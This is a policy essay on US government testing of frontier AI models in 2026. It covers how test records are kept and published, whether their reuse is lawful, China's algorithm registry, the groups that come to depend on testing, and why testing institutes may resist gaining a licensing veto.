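The public announcement of the agreements stayed on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. On 11 May, Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the link led to an error message and later to the centre's own site. In June, a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources who said that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI. The agreements seem to have survived, since the centre kept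 testing models that summer. If a statute required the testing, at least the arrangement's existence would remain on record in public law even if an agency deleted the web page announcing it.

### What the testers measure and what they keep

The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. An exercise like this can leave behind the full transcripts of what the model did, the test questions, the code that ran them and a note of every setting, as well as a headline score, which is the easiest of these to store but the least useful alone.

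According to US AISI, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave a model the same standard set of school mathematics problems in an early joint exercise. All three first showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points, and the institutes had to share their code and output logs to find out why. A regulator who inherited only the three scores could not have told whether the difference came from the model or from the testers.

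US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its appendices explain how the American team developed an AI system to grade the model's answers, and include the instructions the team gave that grader. A sceptic could read those instructions and argue that the grader had marked too harshly.

Under a voluntary agreement, a company can ask testers to delete transcripts when the access period ends, or run the model on its own servers and keep the logs there. Federal law requires agencies to preserve their records, but this doesn't cover records they never received. A mandate could require developers to hand over the logs and identify the exact version tested. It would need to do so explicitly, because requiring developers to let the government test a model does not clearly entitle the government to keep the evidence.

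Technical progress may make it harder to build records that a later regulator could use. Edwards reported that in March 2026 the US centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could persuade nervous companies to submit more sensitive material, but they could also leave the government with a test result and little of the evidence behind it. That may be enough for a briefing, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a licence.

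Some proposed laws would put the records outside government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to verify models. These organisations may test competently, but unless the law requires them to hand over their files, the government could run such a system for years and hold few of the records it produced.

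### Whether another agency may use the results

A stored test result helps a later regulator only if the regulator may lawfully use it. American policy on such use was mixed in 2026. The AI Action Plan directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware. But the House science committee's bill on the US centre would bar regulators from using material against the developer that gave it to the centre.

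The bill's restriction has a sensible purpose, since companies will volunteer fewer embarrassing details about their safeguards if a regulator can use those details against them. In a voluntary programme, it may be reasonable for the government to promise not to do so in exchange for candour. Under a mandate, it would have less reason to make that promise because companies have to submit their models anyway, though testers would still want engineers to speak freely.

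The restriction's reach depends on what counts as information from the developer. Suppose the centre's staff find that a model can plan an attack on a waterworks. The developer would argue that the finding came from its model, so it is protected. A regulator would answer that the developer supplied only the model and that government staff produced the finding. If the developer is right, a licensing authority could inherit the centre's test methods but few of its results on particular companies' models.

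Trade-secret law adds a constraint that a later legislature cannot simply repeal. In the leading American case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data in order to sell pesticides. Congress changed the rules in 1978 to let the agency disclose much of this data and use it to judge other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation for using data it had received between 1972 and 1978 under an explicit promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the terms when it handed the data over.

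If courts treated AI evaluations as they have treated pesticide data, the first version of a testing law would matter a great deal. A future licensing authority could use the test results at little cost if the mandate had announced from the start that such an authority might use them, but using them might be expensive if the mandate had promised confidentiality to get through Congress. This is an extrapolation, and a court might see a tester's own measurements differently from a company's data. Still, anyone who wants an access-only mandate to lead to licensing should care more about its reuse clause than about the size of its fines.

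Even if a later regulator could lawfully reuse the test records, officials might not consult them. The US centre's tests had little influence when its own parent department restricted Mythos and Fable, and Transformer describes the centre as similarly peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A licensing law could fix this by requiring officials to base each decision on test results. A mandate that only gives testers access to models could not include such a rule, because officials make no release decisions under it.

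### The instruction to stop publishing

Until June 2026 the centre published its assessments, so a future regulator could have read part of the record. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing them while the administration implemented the executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. The centre could still test models and advise other agencies.

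The newspaper's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow deployment. All of this comes from unnamed sources, so the motives are less certain than the halt.

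Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) noted that the order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He welcomed the security agencies' involvement and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. But he argued that open findings help all AI research, and that the centre's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

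In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, followed with a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to justify the halt by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). The accompanying press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), criticised the centre in particular for no longer publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The letter cites a preliminary American and British evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the halt seems to have had at least one exception. In November, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

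Members of both parties wanted the reports back, but both letters relied heavily on what the centre had revealed about Chinese models. A compromise that restored only the reports on foreign models would satisfy much of this demand, but it would not help a body that licensed American models, because that body would need a record of American ones.

### What secrecy would cost a licensing authority

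If a new authority refuses to license a model that completes 70% of the waterworks attack, the refusal looks reasonable when earlier models completed 40%, but arbitrary when several models already on sale complete 68%. A developer can check these scores before applying if the record is public. If it is classified, the authority may know the scores but will struggle to show them to a company, a court or the voters.

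Secrecy also stops outsiders from catching mistakes, which are common in a young science, as the five-point disagreement over school mathematics suggests. Some critics fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. That fear may be unfounded, but outsiders cannot check for interference without seeing the findings.

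Developers learn what a regulator will accept largely from precedent, but by August 2026 the United States had restricted or delayed several models without giving developers much precedent to learn from. That month, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models" and complained of uncertainty for the industry and for national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). On the same day, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date.

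The security case for secrecy is still serious. A report that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control systems helps both the people who defend those systems and the people who attack them. An attacker with forty such reports would know which model to use for each step of an attack. Developers may also withhold details of their safeguards if they expect those details to be published.

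The Pentagon used a version of the same argument in 2026, when its office for operational testing removed its public reports on weapons from its website. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics doubted this explanation because the department had already cut the office's staff by about 74%. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. This requirement did not prevent the removal, but the members of Congress who protested could cite it, while Budd and Khanna had no legal obligation to cite. A publication clause in an AI testing mandate would probably provide similarly limited protection.

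The argument for secrecy is also weaker for AI models than for weapons. A foreign government can usually open an account with an American AI company and test a model the day it comes out, whereas it can't buy an American missile to test. Secrecy is most useful when outsiders can't repeat the test, as with unreleased models and versions without safeguards. A testing institution could therefore publish its methods and broad results for released models and share the rest only with officials who have clearance.

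Such a compromise would preserve most of what a licensing authority needs, provided the authority could see the classified part. Under the June order, security agencies would hold much of that part. A licensing authority in the Commerce Department might have to get its baseline from the NSA, and Congress might conclude that the agency with the records should issue the licences.

### Why a long record can stop being comparable

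Even a complete and open record can lose its value, because models can reach the highest score a test allows. Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 95. Four successive models score 60, 85, 94 and 95. The fourth may be far more capable than the third, but the test can no longer measure the difference, a problem testers call saturation. If they switch to a harder test and the next model scores 30, nobody can tell from the two scores how much AI has improved.

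Testers usually address this by running some older models on the new test as well. If the third model gets 12 and the fourth gets 24, the testers can link the two series, and they also learn that the models differ much more than the one-point gap on the old test suggested. But this requires access to the older models, which developers often retire. The 2024 memoranda provided for access after release, but that helps only while a company maintains both the agreement and the model. A short clause in a mandate could keep the record useful for much longer by requiring developers to keep a testable copy of each covered model for, say, five years.

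Tests also lose value when models have seen the questions. This is one reason Scale AI, an American data company, worked with the US centre to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released after the centre's latest change of name. Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure that none had seen these questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Existing tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The best models answered about 67% correctly. That score can't be compared with scores on the older tests, because DualChem measures something different. But Scale tested roughly 30 models, so later DualChem results can be compared with theirs.

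A regulator would want test results to be both trustworthy and easy for outsiders to check, but DualChem also shows that these goals can conflict. Keeping the questions secret makes the results more trustworthy, because developers cannot train on the questions, but it also makes the results harder to check. A licensing authority could let independent reviewers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. An institute with no veto could do the same, and would have time to work out the arrangement before a product launch depended on it.

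### How China reused an information duty

China is the clearest case of a government building stricter AI rules on top of a duty to supply information. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, took effect in March 2022. They required companies whose services could influence public opinion to file details with a new algorithm registry within ten working days of launching the service. Because this filing came after launch, it could not delay a service's release.

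*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes how later rules used the same registry. Rules on synthetic media, in force from January 2023, and on generative AI, in force from that August, both required companies to file with it. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because officials who had already designed the forms and learned what to ask could write each new rule more easily than the last.

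The later rules came close to licensing for public chatbots. The generative AI rules added a security assessment, and in practice companies waited for official clearance before opening their chatbots to everyone. In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to maintain at least 2,000 test questions and set a pass mark of 90% for acceptable answers in a sample. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, counted 302 generative AI services that had completed a separate filing for such products. This was layering, in Mahoney and Thelen's terms, because the original registry continued alongside the new filing, and the regulator was still publishing new batches of registered algorithms in 2025.

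The comparison with an access-only mandate is strongest on administration. The registry gave officials standard forms, a channel to companies and practice in using both, and they reused all of it within about eighteen months. An American or British government that had required testing for several years could expect to save similar effort, as long as its law did not forbid reuse.

The Chinese case is good evidence that an information duty makes later control easier to set up, but it is little evidence of whether a legislature that has chosen testing without a veto will later want one. Chinese companies described their own algorithms, and the registry gave officials no routine right to test them. The Cyberspace Administration already had wide powers over online services, so it never had to move from only collecting information to blocking products. It also led the drafting of all three sets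 of rules, did not have to persuade an elected legislature, and was unlikely to be overruled by courts. The generative AI rules came months after ChatGPT had alarmed governments around the world, so China might have adopted them without a registry.

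## Who comes to depend on government testing

Trained staff and usable records would make a licensing authority easier to set up, but someone would still have to fight for one. An access-only mandate would probably attract defenders quickly, because it would give several groups money, work or information. It is much less clear that those groups would support licensing, since many of them could benefit from testing alone and gain nothing from a veto.

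### How a policy recruits supporters

Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a testing mandate costs taxpayers $60 million a year, all paid to four contractors that build tests. Each contractor gets $15 million on average, while the country's 130 million households pay about 46 cents each. If the mandate faces repeal, the contractors have good reason to hire lobbyists, but 46 cents is too little to move a household to write a letter. The people whom testing protects, such as the customers of a waterworks, are just as scattered and will rarely know that a test protected them.

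Compliance can also turn reluctant companies into supporters. A developer might spend $20 million building a secure facility for government testers and another $3 million a year running it. Once the facility is built, repealing the law would save only the annual $3 million. A rival that the law does not cover can launch sooner and more cheaply, so the developer has a good reason to want the law extended to that rival. It has much less reason to want the government to have a veto over launches, because its own could be blocked.

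Compulsory testing would also create careers. In *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (2014), Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons studied instrument constituencies, which are networks of people and organisations that depend on one policy tool for their living and promote it. Their case was emissions trading, in which a government caps pollution and lets companies trade permits to pollute. Environmental economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses hoping to profit from permit markets developed the tool and spread it. Members of such a network expect the tool to work and to provide them with jobs and influence.

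Emissions-trading consultants defend emissions trading as pensioners defend their pensions, but they also look for new things to trade. They are part of an instrument constituency, a group whose work depends on a policy tool and who promote its use. If AI testing acquires such a constituency, its members will probably respond to a disaster by recommending better tests on more models. They might also recommend a veto if they expected to do the testing it depended on.

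The concept explains who promotes a tool better than it predicts whether they will succeed. Researchers who start with a tool that spread around the world will nearly always find enthusiasts behind it, but tools that did not spread may have had enthusiasts too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The developers have left the most detailed evidence, though all of it comes from companies that had already accepted voluntary testing.

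In its policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI asked Congress to make the US centre permanent and give it more money and authority. Once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The centre would recommend fixes but would not "approve or block deployments". If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to disclose the findings and how they had responded.

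This is very close to an access-only mandate, but the condition about capacity leaves a large gap. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the obligations listed in the paper actually form a sequence, and that OpenAI did not state its prerequisites. Somebody would have to decide when the centre was ready, and Congress could postpone the mandate indefinitely, without voting against it, by keeping the centre's budget at $10 million a year.

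The day after OpenAI published the paper, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), he would also ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI wanted the department to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, accurately described this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models rather than the authority to block them. But she also took it as an argument for keeping testing voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the policy paper, since OpenAI was willing to accept compulsory testing and objected to compulsory approval.

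In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains a power to block. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safeguards continuously.

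Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines such a risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds would cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill stops short of licensing because a developer could release a model unless the government intervened.

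OpenAI moved some way towards this bill in September. On the 9th, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national regulation before it adjourned and offered the June paper as a path to it, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) included evaluation gates before deployment among the company's demands. In Lehane's post, though, the gate is a check that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before wider use inside the company, which is far from a requirement that Congress imposes on every release. Lehane did call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask Congress to let an agency enforce them.

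On 15 September, OpenAI's Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. OpenAI had already asked for annual independent audits in a June paper, so only its endorsement of a particular bill's audit provision was new. It supported only parts of the bill, so its endorsement of the audits does not establish that it also supported emergency orders.

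Anthropic went further in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the company had shown lawmakers a draft bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report such risks within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

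Anthropic's support for a power to block looks less surprising given that, in June, the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft would explicitly prohibit every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would likewise make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Both proposals create a legal power to stop models but also limit powers the government may already have, so a company can sincerely want such a law and expect fewer interruptions under it.

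### Why the companies moved

If policy feedback explained these positions, the developers with the longest experience of government testing should be the keenest to extend it, and this is roughly the case. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US centre in 2024, almost two years before Google, Microsoft and xAI, and both later proposed federal laws. But the agreements were voluntary, so the companies that signed first were presumably the ones that minded testing least. A mandate would provide better evidence, because researchers could see whether companies that had resisted testing came to support it after several years of compliance.

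Feedback is clearer in the design of OpenAI's proposal. The company listed its work with the centre among the existing building blocks for a federal framework and wanted Congress to expand the centre. The testing programme seems to have shaped what OpenAI asked for, even if it did not make the company want regulation.

Fear of the models explains some of the timing. Lehane wrote that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had previously declined to endorse, after reconsidering them "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". A company's account of its own motives is not the best evidence, but the dates are consistent with it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, between its June paper and its September appeal. That attack cannot explain why OpenAI had asked for compulsory testing seven weeks earlier, though earlier alarms might. It better explains the urgency in September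 and Lehane's willingness to accept imperfect bills.

OpenAI was already seeking relief from state AI rules in March 2025, when it proposed that companies receive it in return for voluntarily sharing models with the federal government. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane suggested the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, could be the main point of contact. In a June 2026 paper, OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its draft is consistent with that position if the proposed federal law counts as strong.

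OpenAI had a second way to get a national standard, through state laws. In July, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that the company was lobbying for state safety laws that the industry could accept while federal legislation stalled. OpenAI hoped that if enough states passed similar laws, Congress would adopt the same rules nationally.

Companies want a federal statute because it could override state law, but that does not by itself explain why they would include testing in it. They would probably do so because Congress had refused to override state laws without a concession. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After that defeat, companies had to offer something, and they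 were already doing testing. If this explanation is right, voluntary testing made it easier for companies to accept a mandate, which is a modest form of policy feedback.

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive. If the companies mainly wanted relief from the states, their enthusiasm should fade. If they stay just as supportive, fear of the models or real acceptance of oversight would better explain their support.

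For now, the dates suggest that the companies' longest-standing motive is to override state law, and that the incidents added urgency. Policy feedback explains the form of the proposals better than it explains why the companies want a law.

### Private auditors as allies and rivals

The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers a few very rich clients that are legally required to use them, and would let the verifiers see unredacted material at any time. The bill's summary does not mention requiring developers to submit models to government testers. Private verifiers would therefore have a legal right to the kind of access that the US centre still gets by agreement.

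Verifiers would also compete with the centre for staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects the new industry to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. The hypothetical institute described earlier hires 30 people a year and loses 25% of its staff annually. If better-paid jobs at verifiers raised that loss to 35%, its staff would eventually level off at about 86 instead of 120, and the number with at least two years' service would fall from about 68 to 36.

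Private auditors could still become allies of the government tester if it set their standards. In OpenAI's June proposal, the US centre would certify outside assessors, develop their methods and give some of them grants, so the assessors would have reason to want a capable and well-funded centre. A June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, also had the centre license the verifiers. The July bill gave that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the verifiers would have less reason to care what happened to the centre.

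Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It can avoid revocation on that ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This usefully encourages verifiers to record every weakness they find, but gives them little reason to demand that anyone stop a release, except in the extreme cases they must refer to the Commerce Secretary.

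Developers would also pay their own examiners. For its separate annual compliance audits, the bill would prohibit developers and auditors from tying payment to the result or holding a financial interest in each other. These precautions are sensible, but a verifier with five clients would still lose a fifth of its business if one left, and the client would not need to give a reason. The sponsors evidently see this danger, because the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

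Compliance audits might also add little to the government's own records, because a developer could protect sensitive information by making auditors work on its premises and limiting what they write down or copy.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for private auditors without any law requiring them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The accord has no common auditor appointed by government and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press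 ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress codified the accord as it stood, developers would have to be audited by firms they choose, while government testing would remain voluntary. Anyone who then proposed an access-only mandate would have to explain why the country needed a second set of examiners.

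The bill and the accord suggest that private auditors will probably support testing in general but compete with government testers. Their attitude to licensing would depend on who did the testing, because they would gain a great deal of business from a law that required a private certificate before every release and lose much of it under a law that allowed only civil servants to do the work.

### Security agencies, legislators and safety groups

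Security agencies gain from testing because early access to a model lets them see what attackers will soon be able to do, and perhaps what their own staff could do with it. The June 2026 executive order asks companies to provide models up to 30 days before full release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the order as a continuation of the voluntary commitments of 2023, with the focus shifted towards cybersecurity and national security. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

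Access alone meets most of these agencies' needs. A licensing system would bring them extra work and might require them to defend classified findings in court. They could come to want a veto if companies kept releasing models they considered dangerous, but a voluntary order does not commit them to seeking one. Under an access-only mandate, they would probably defend the testing strongly but give licensing only lukewarm support.

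Legislators can get credit for supporting either voluntary testing or a power to block models, and Obernolte has sponsored bills for both. H.R. 9363, his bill on the US centre, would keep testing voluntary and bar the centre's director from regulating. His FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block models on referral from private verifiers. This is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, and it fits poorly with the stepping-stone prediction because Congress could create a veto over dangerous models that relies on private verifiers instead of the government testers.

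The main obstacle to the bill in 2026 was that it would override state law. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called this a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, still thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Opposing the bill therefore did not always mean opposing federal control of dangerous models.

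In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a reason to expect more legislation, but not necessarily on model testing, because people can dislike a data centre near their home without having a view on testing.

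Safety organisations are the most natural supporters of a veto, yet in June 2026 they spent much of their effort on state law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls overriding state law a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois. These groups rarely depend on testing for their income, so they can call it inadequate more freely than auditors or testers can.

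The table separates support for testing from support for a power to block.

| Group | Date in 2026 | Testing or outside evaluation | Power to block | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June | Supported compulsory government testing once the US centre was ready | Opposed | OpenAI, Reuters |
| OpenAI | September | Also backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits | No clear endorsement | Lehane, CBS News |
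| Anthropic | October | Supported compulsory testing by developers and outside evaluation | Supported, by court order and for imminent risks | CNA |
| Private evaluators and auditors | July | Would gain clients and access under the FRONTIER Act | Inferred: depends on who would do the testing | Office of Rep. Trahan |
| Security agencies | June | Gained early access under a voluntary order | Inferred: little need for one | Skadden |
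| Obernolte and Trahan | July | Supported compulsory outside verification | Supported, through temporary orders | Office of Rep. Trahan |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and Alliance for Secure AI | June | The Alliance praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk | Their statements concentrated on state law | Roll Call |

Support for some kind of testing is broad, but only one developer and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors explicitly support giving officials the power to block, and they would limit it to emergencies. Nobody in the table asked for approval before every release.

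### What climate policy suggests

The most direct argument that mild early measures can create supporters for strict ones comes from research on climate policy. Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman made this argument in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015). A carbon price imposes visible costs on powerful industries, so it has many opponents and few supporters. Subsidies and guaranteed prices for renewable energy instead create companies, investors and workers with a financial stake in it. Once these groups have grown, they can support a carbon price, which makes their competitors' fuel more expensive.

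Meckling and his co-authors compared when jurisdictions adopted support for renewable energy and when they adopted carbon pricing. Most places with a carbon price had supported renewables first. This fits their argument, but the order of adoption is weak evidence of cause. Voters who care about the climate may produce subsidies in one decade and a carbon price in the next, even if the subsidised companies never lobby.

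Michael Pahle and seven co-authors, including all four from the earlier article, developed the idea in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They identified four kinds of barrier to stricter policy: its cost, the power of the groups that lose from it, weak institutions, and the worry that other countries will free-ride. An early policy can help a later one by lowering any of these. They used Germany and California as examples, which allowed them to follow the steps in some detail. But both were successes in places that led on climate policy, so they cannot show how often a first step fails to produce stricter policy.

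An access-only mandate would plausibly lower two of the four barriers, because testing would get faster and cheaper with practice and the government would have a working institution. The mandate might also reduce free-riding slightly if several countries ran the same tests and trusted each other's results. The remaining barrier, the power of the groups that lose from restrictions, is harder to lower because the climate argument relies on a new industry that profits when government restricts the old one. Solar companies profit from limits on coal power because they sell a substitute for it. Model evaluators have no substitute for a dangerous model to sell, and they need developers to keep producing models for them to test.

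Even a new industry may defend the policy that created it. Germany's renewable energy associations supported ambitious climate targets but objected when the government moved to replace guaranteed prices with auctions. An AI testing industry could campaign for more testing while resisting a licensing system that changed its business.

The nearest equivalent to the solar companies may be developers whose models the government has already tested. In its June paper, OpenAI proposed that federal agencies stop using advanced systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Under such a rule, developers with evaluated models would gain sales at the expense of those without. The rule would require an evaluation but not a good result, though companies that expected good results would profit if the government began to require them.

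## Why a testing institution may prefer to stay as it is

The testers have a stake in the law too. If a legislature considers licensing, it will ask the head of the testing institute whether the tests are good enough for deciding which models may be released. If the head says "not yet", the bill could fail. That answer might be correct, but the head also has other reasons to prefer that the law stay as it is.

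In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that the heads of American government agencies often care more about autonomy than growth. They want a job that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few enemies. They tend to avoid work far from their agency's main mission or likely to anger the people whose support it needs. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought him more agents but also exposed them to bribery. Exercising a veto over AI models would be unfamiliar work for a testing institute and would anger the companies that supply the models.

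### What a veto would cost the testers

The most immediate reason is that testing institutions depend on companies for access to their models. In 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, but waited five months from Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos to test that model, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic agreed in principle in June and delivered in September. In between, it turned down an invitation to a hearing in the European Parliament, citing short notice. The delay may have had good technical reasons. Still, it shows a testing institution how much its access depends on the company, and the institution may then hesitate to campaign for a law the company opposes.

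Blame is the second reason a testing institute may not want a veto. Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people blame officials when they see an avoidable harm and think those officials were responsible for it. If someone later uses a model the institute tested to cut off a city's water, an institute without a veto can reasonably say that the developer alone decided to release it. It couldn't say that if it had approved the release.

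It would also be blamed for wrong refusals. Drug regulators have usually had less to fear from these than from wrong approvals, because a patient harmed by an approved drug can complain publicly, while a patient who would have benefited from a refused one may never find out. There have been exceptions, as in 1988, when AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against slow approvals. With AI, wrong refusals would draw public criticism from the start, since the applicant might be one of the richest companies in the world and a rival might launch a similar model the following week.

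A veto can earn a testing institution credit as well as blame. The best example is in Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010). In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and her refusal helped make the agency's reputation. But the evidence that she was right came from countries where the drug was already on sale. If an AI model is not released anywhere, nobody may ever learn whether refusing to approve it prevented any harm.

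Scientists' professional identity may also make them reluctant to take on licensing. They earn respect by discovering things and being frank about uncertainty, whereas a licensing official has to turn an uncertain result into a yes or a no. A good scientist may see any pass mark as false precision. That caution is useful in a tester, but it can also mean that scientists never consider the tests good enough to base licensing decisions on.

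Careers are the fourth source of reluctance. How a tester's career hopes affect their work depends on what the next employer values. In Wilson's account of the Federal Trade Commission, many young lawyers were keener to prosecute because trial experience would help them get jobs at private law firms. AI companies value people who can find flaws in models, so an ambitious tester who hopes for a job at OpenAI has good reason to test hard, contrary to the usual suspicion that they will go easy on the company. But AI companies have much less use for someone known for campaigning to let the government block their products.

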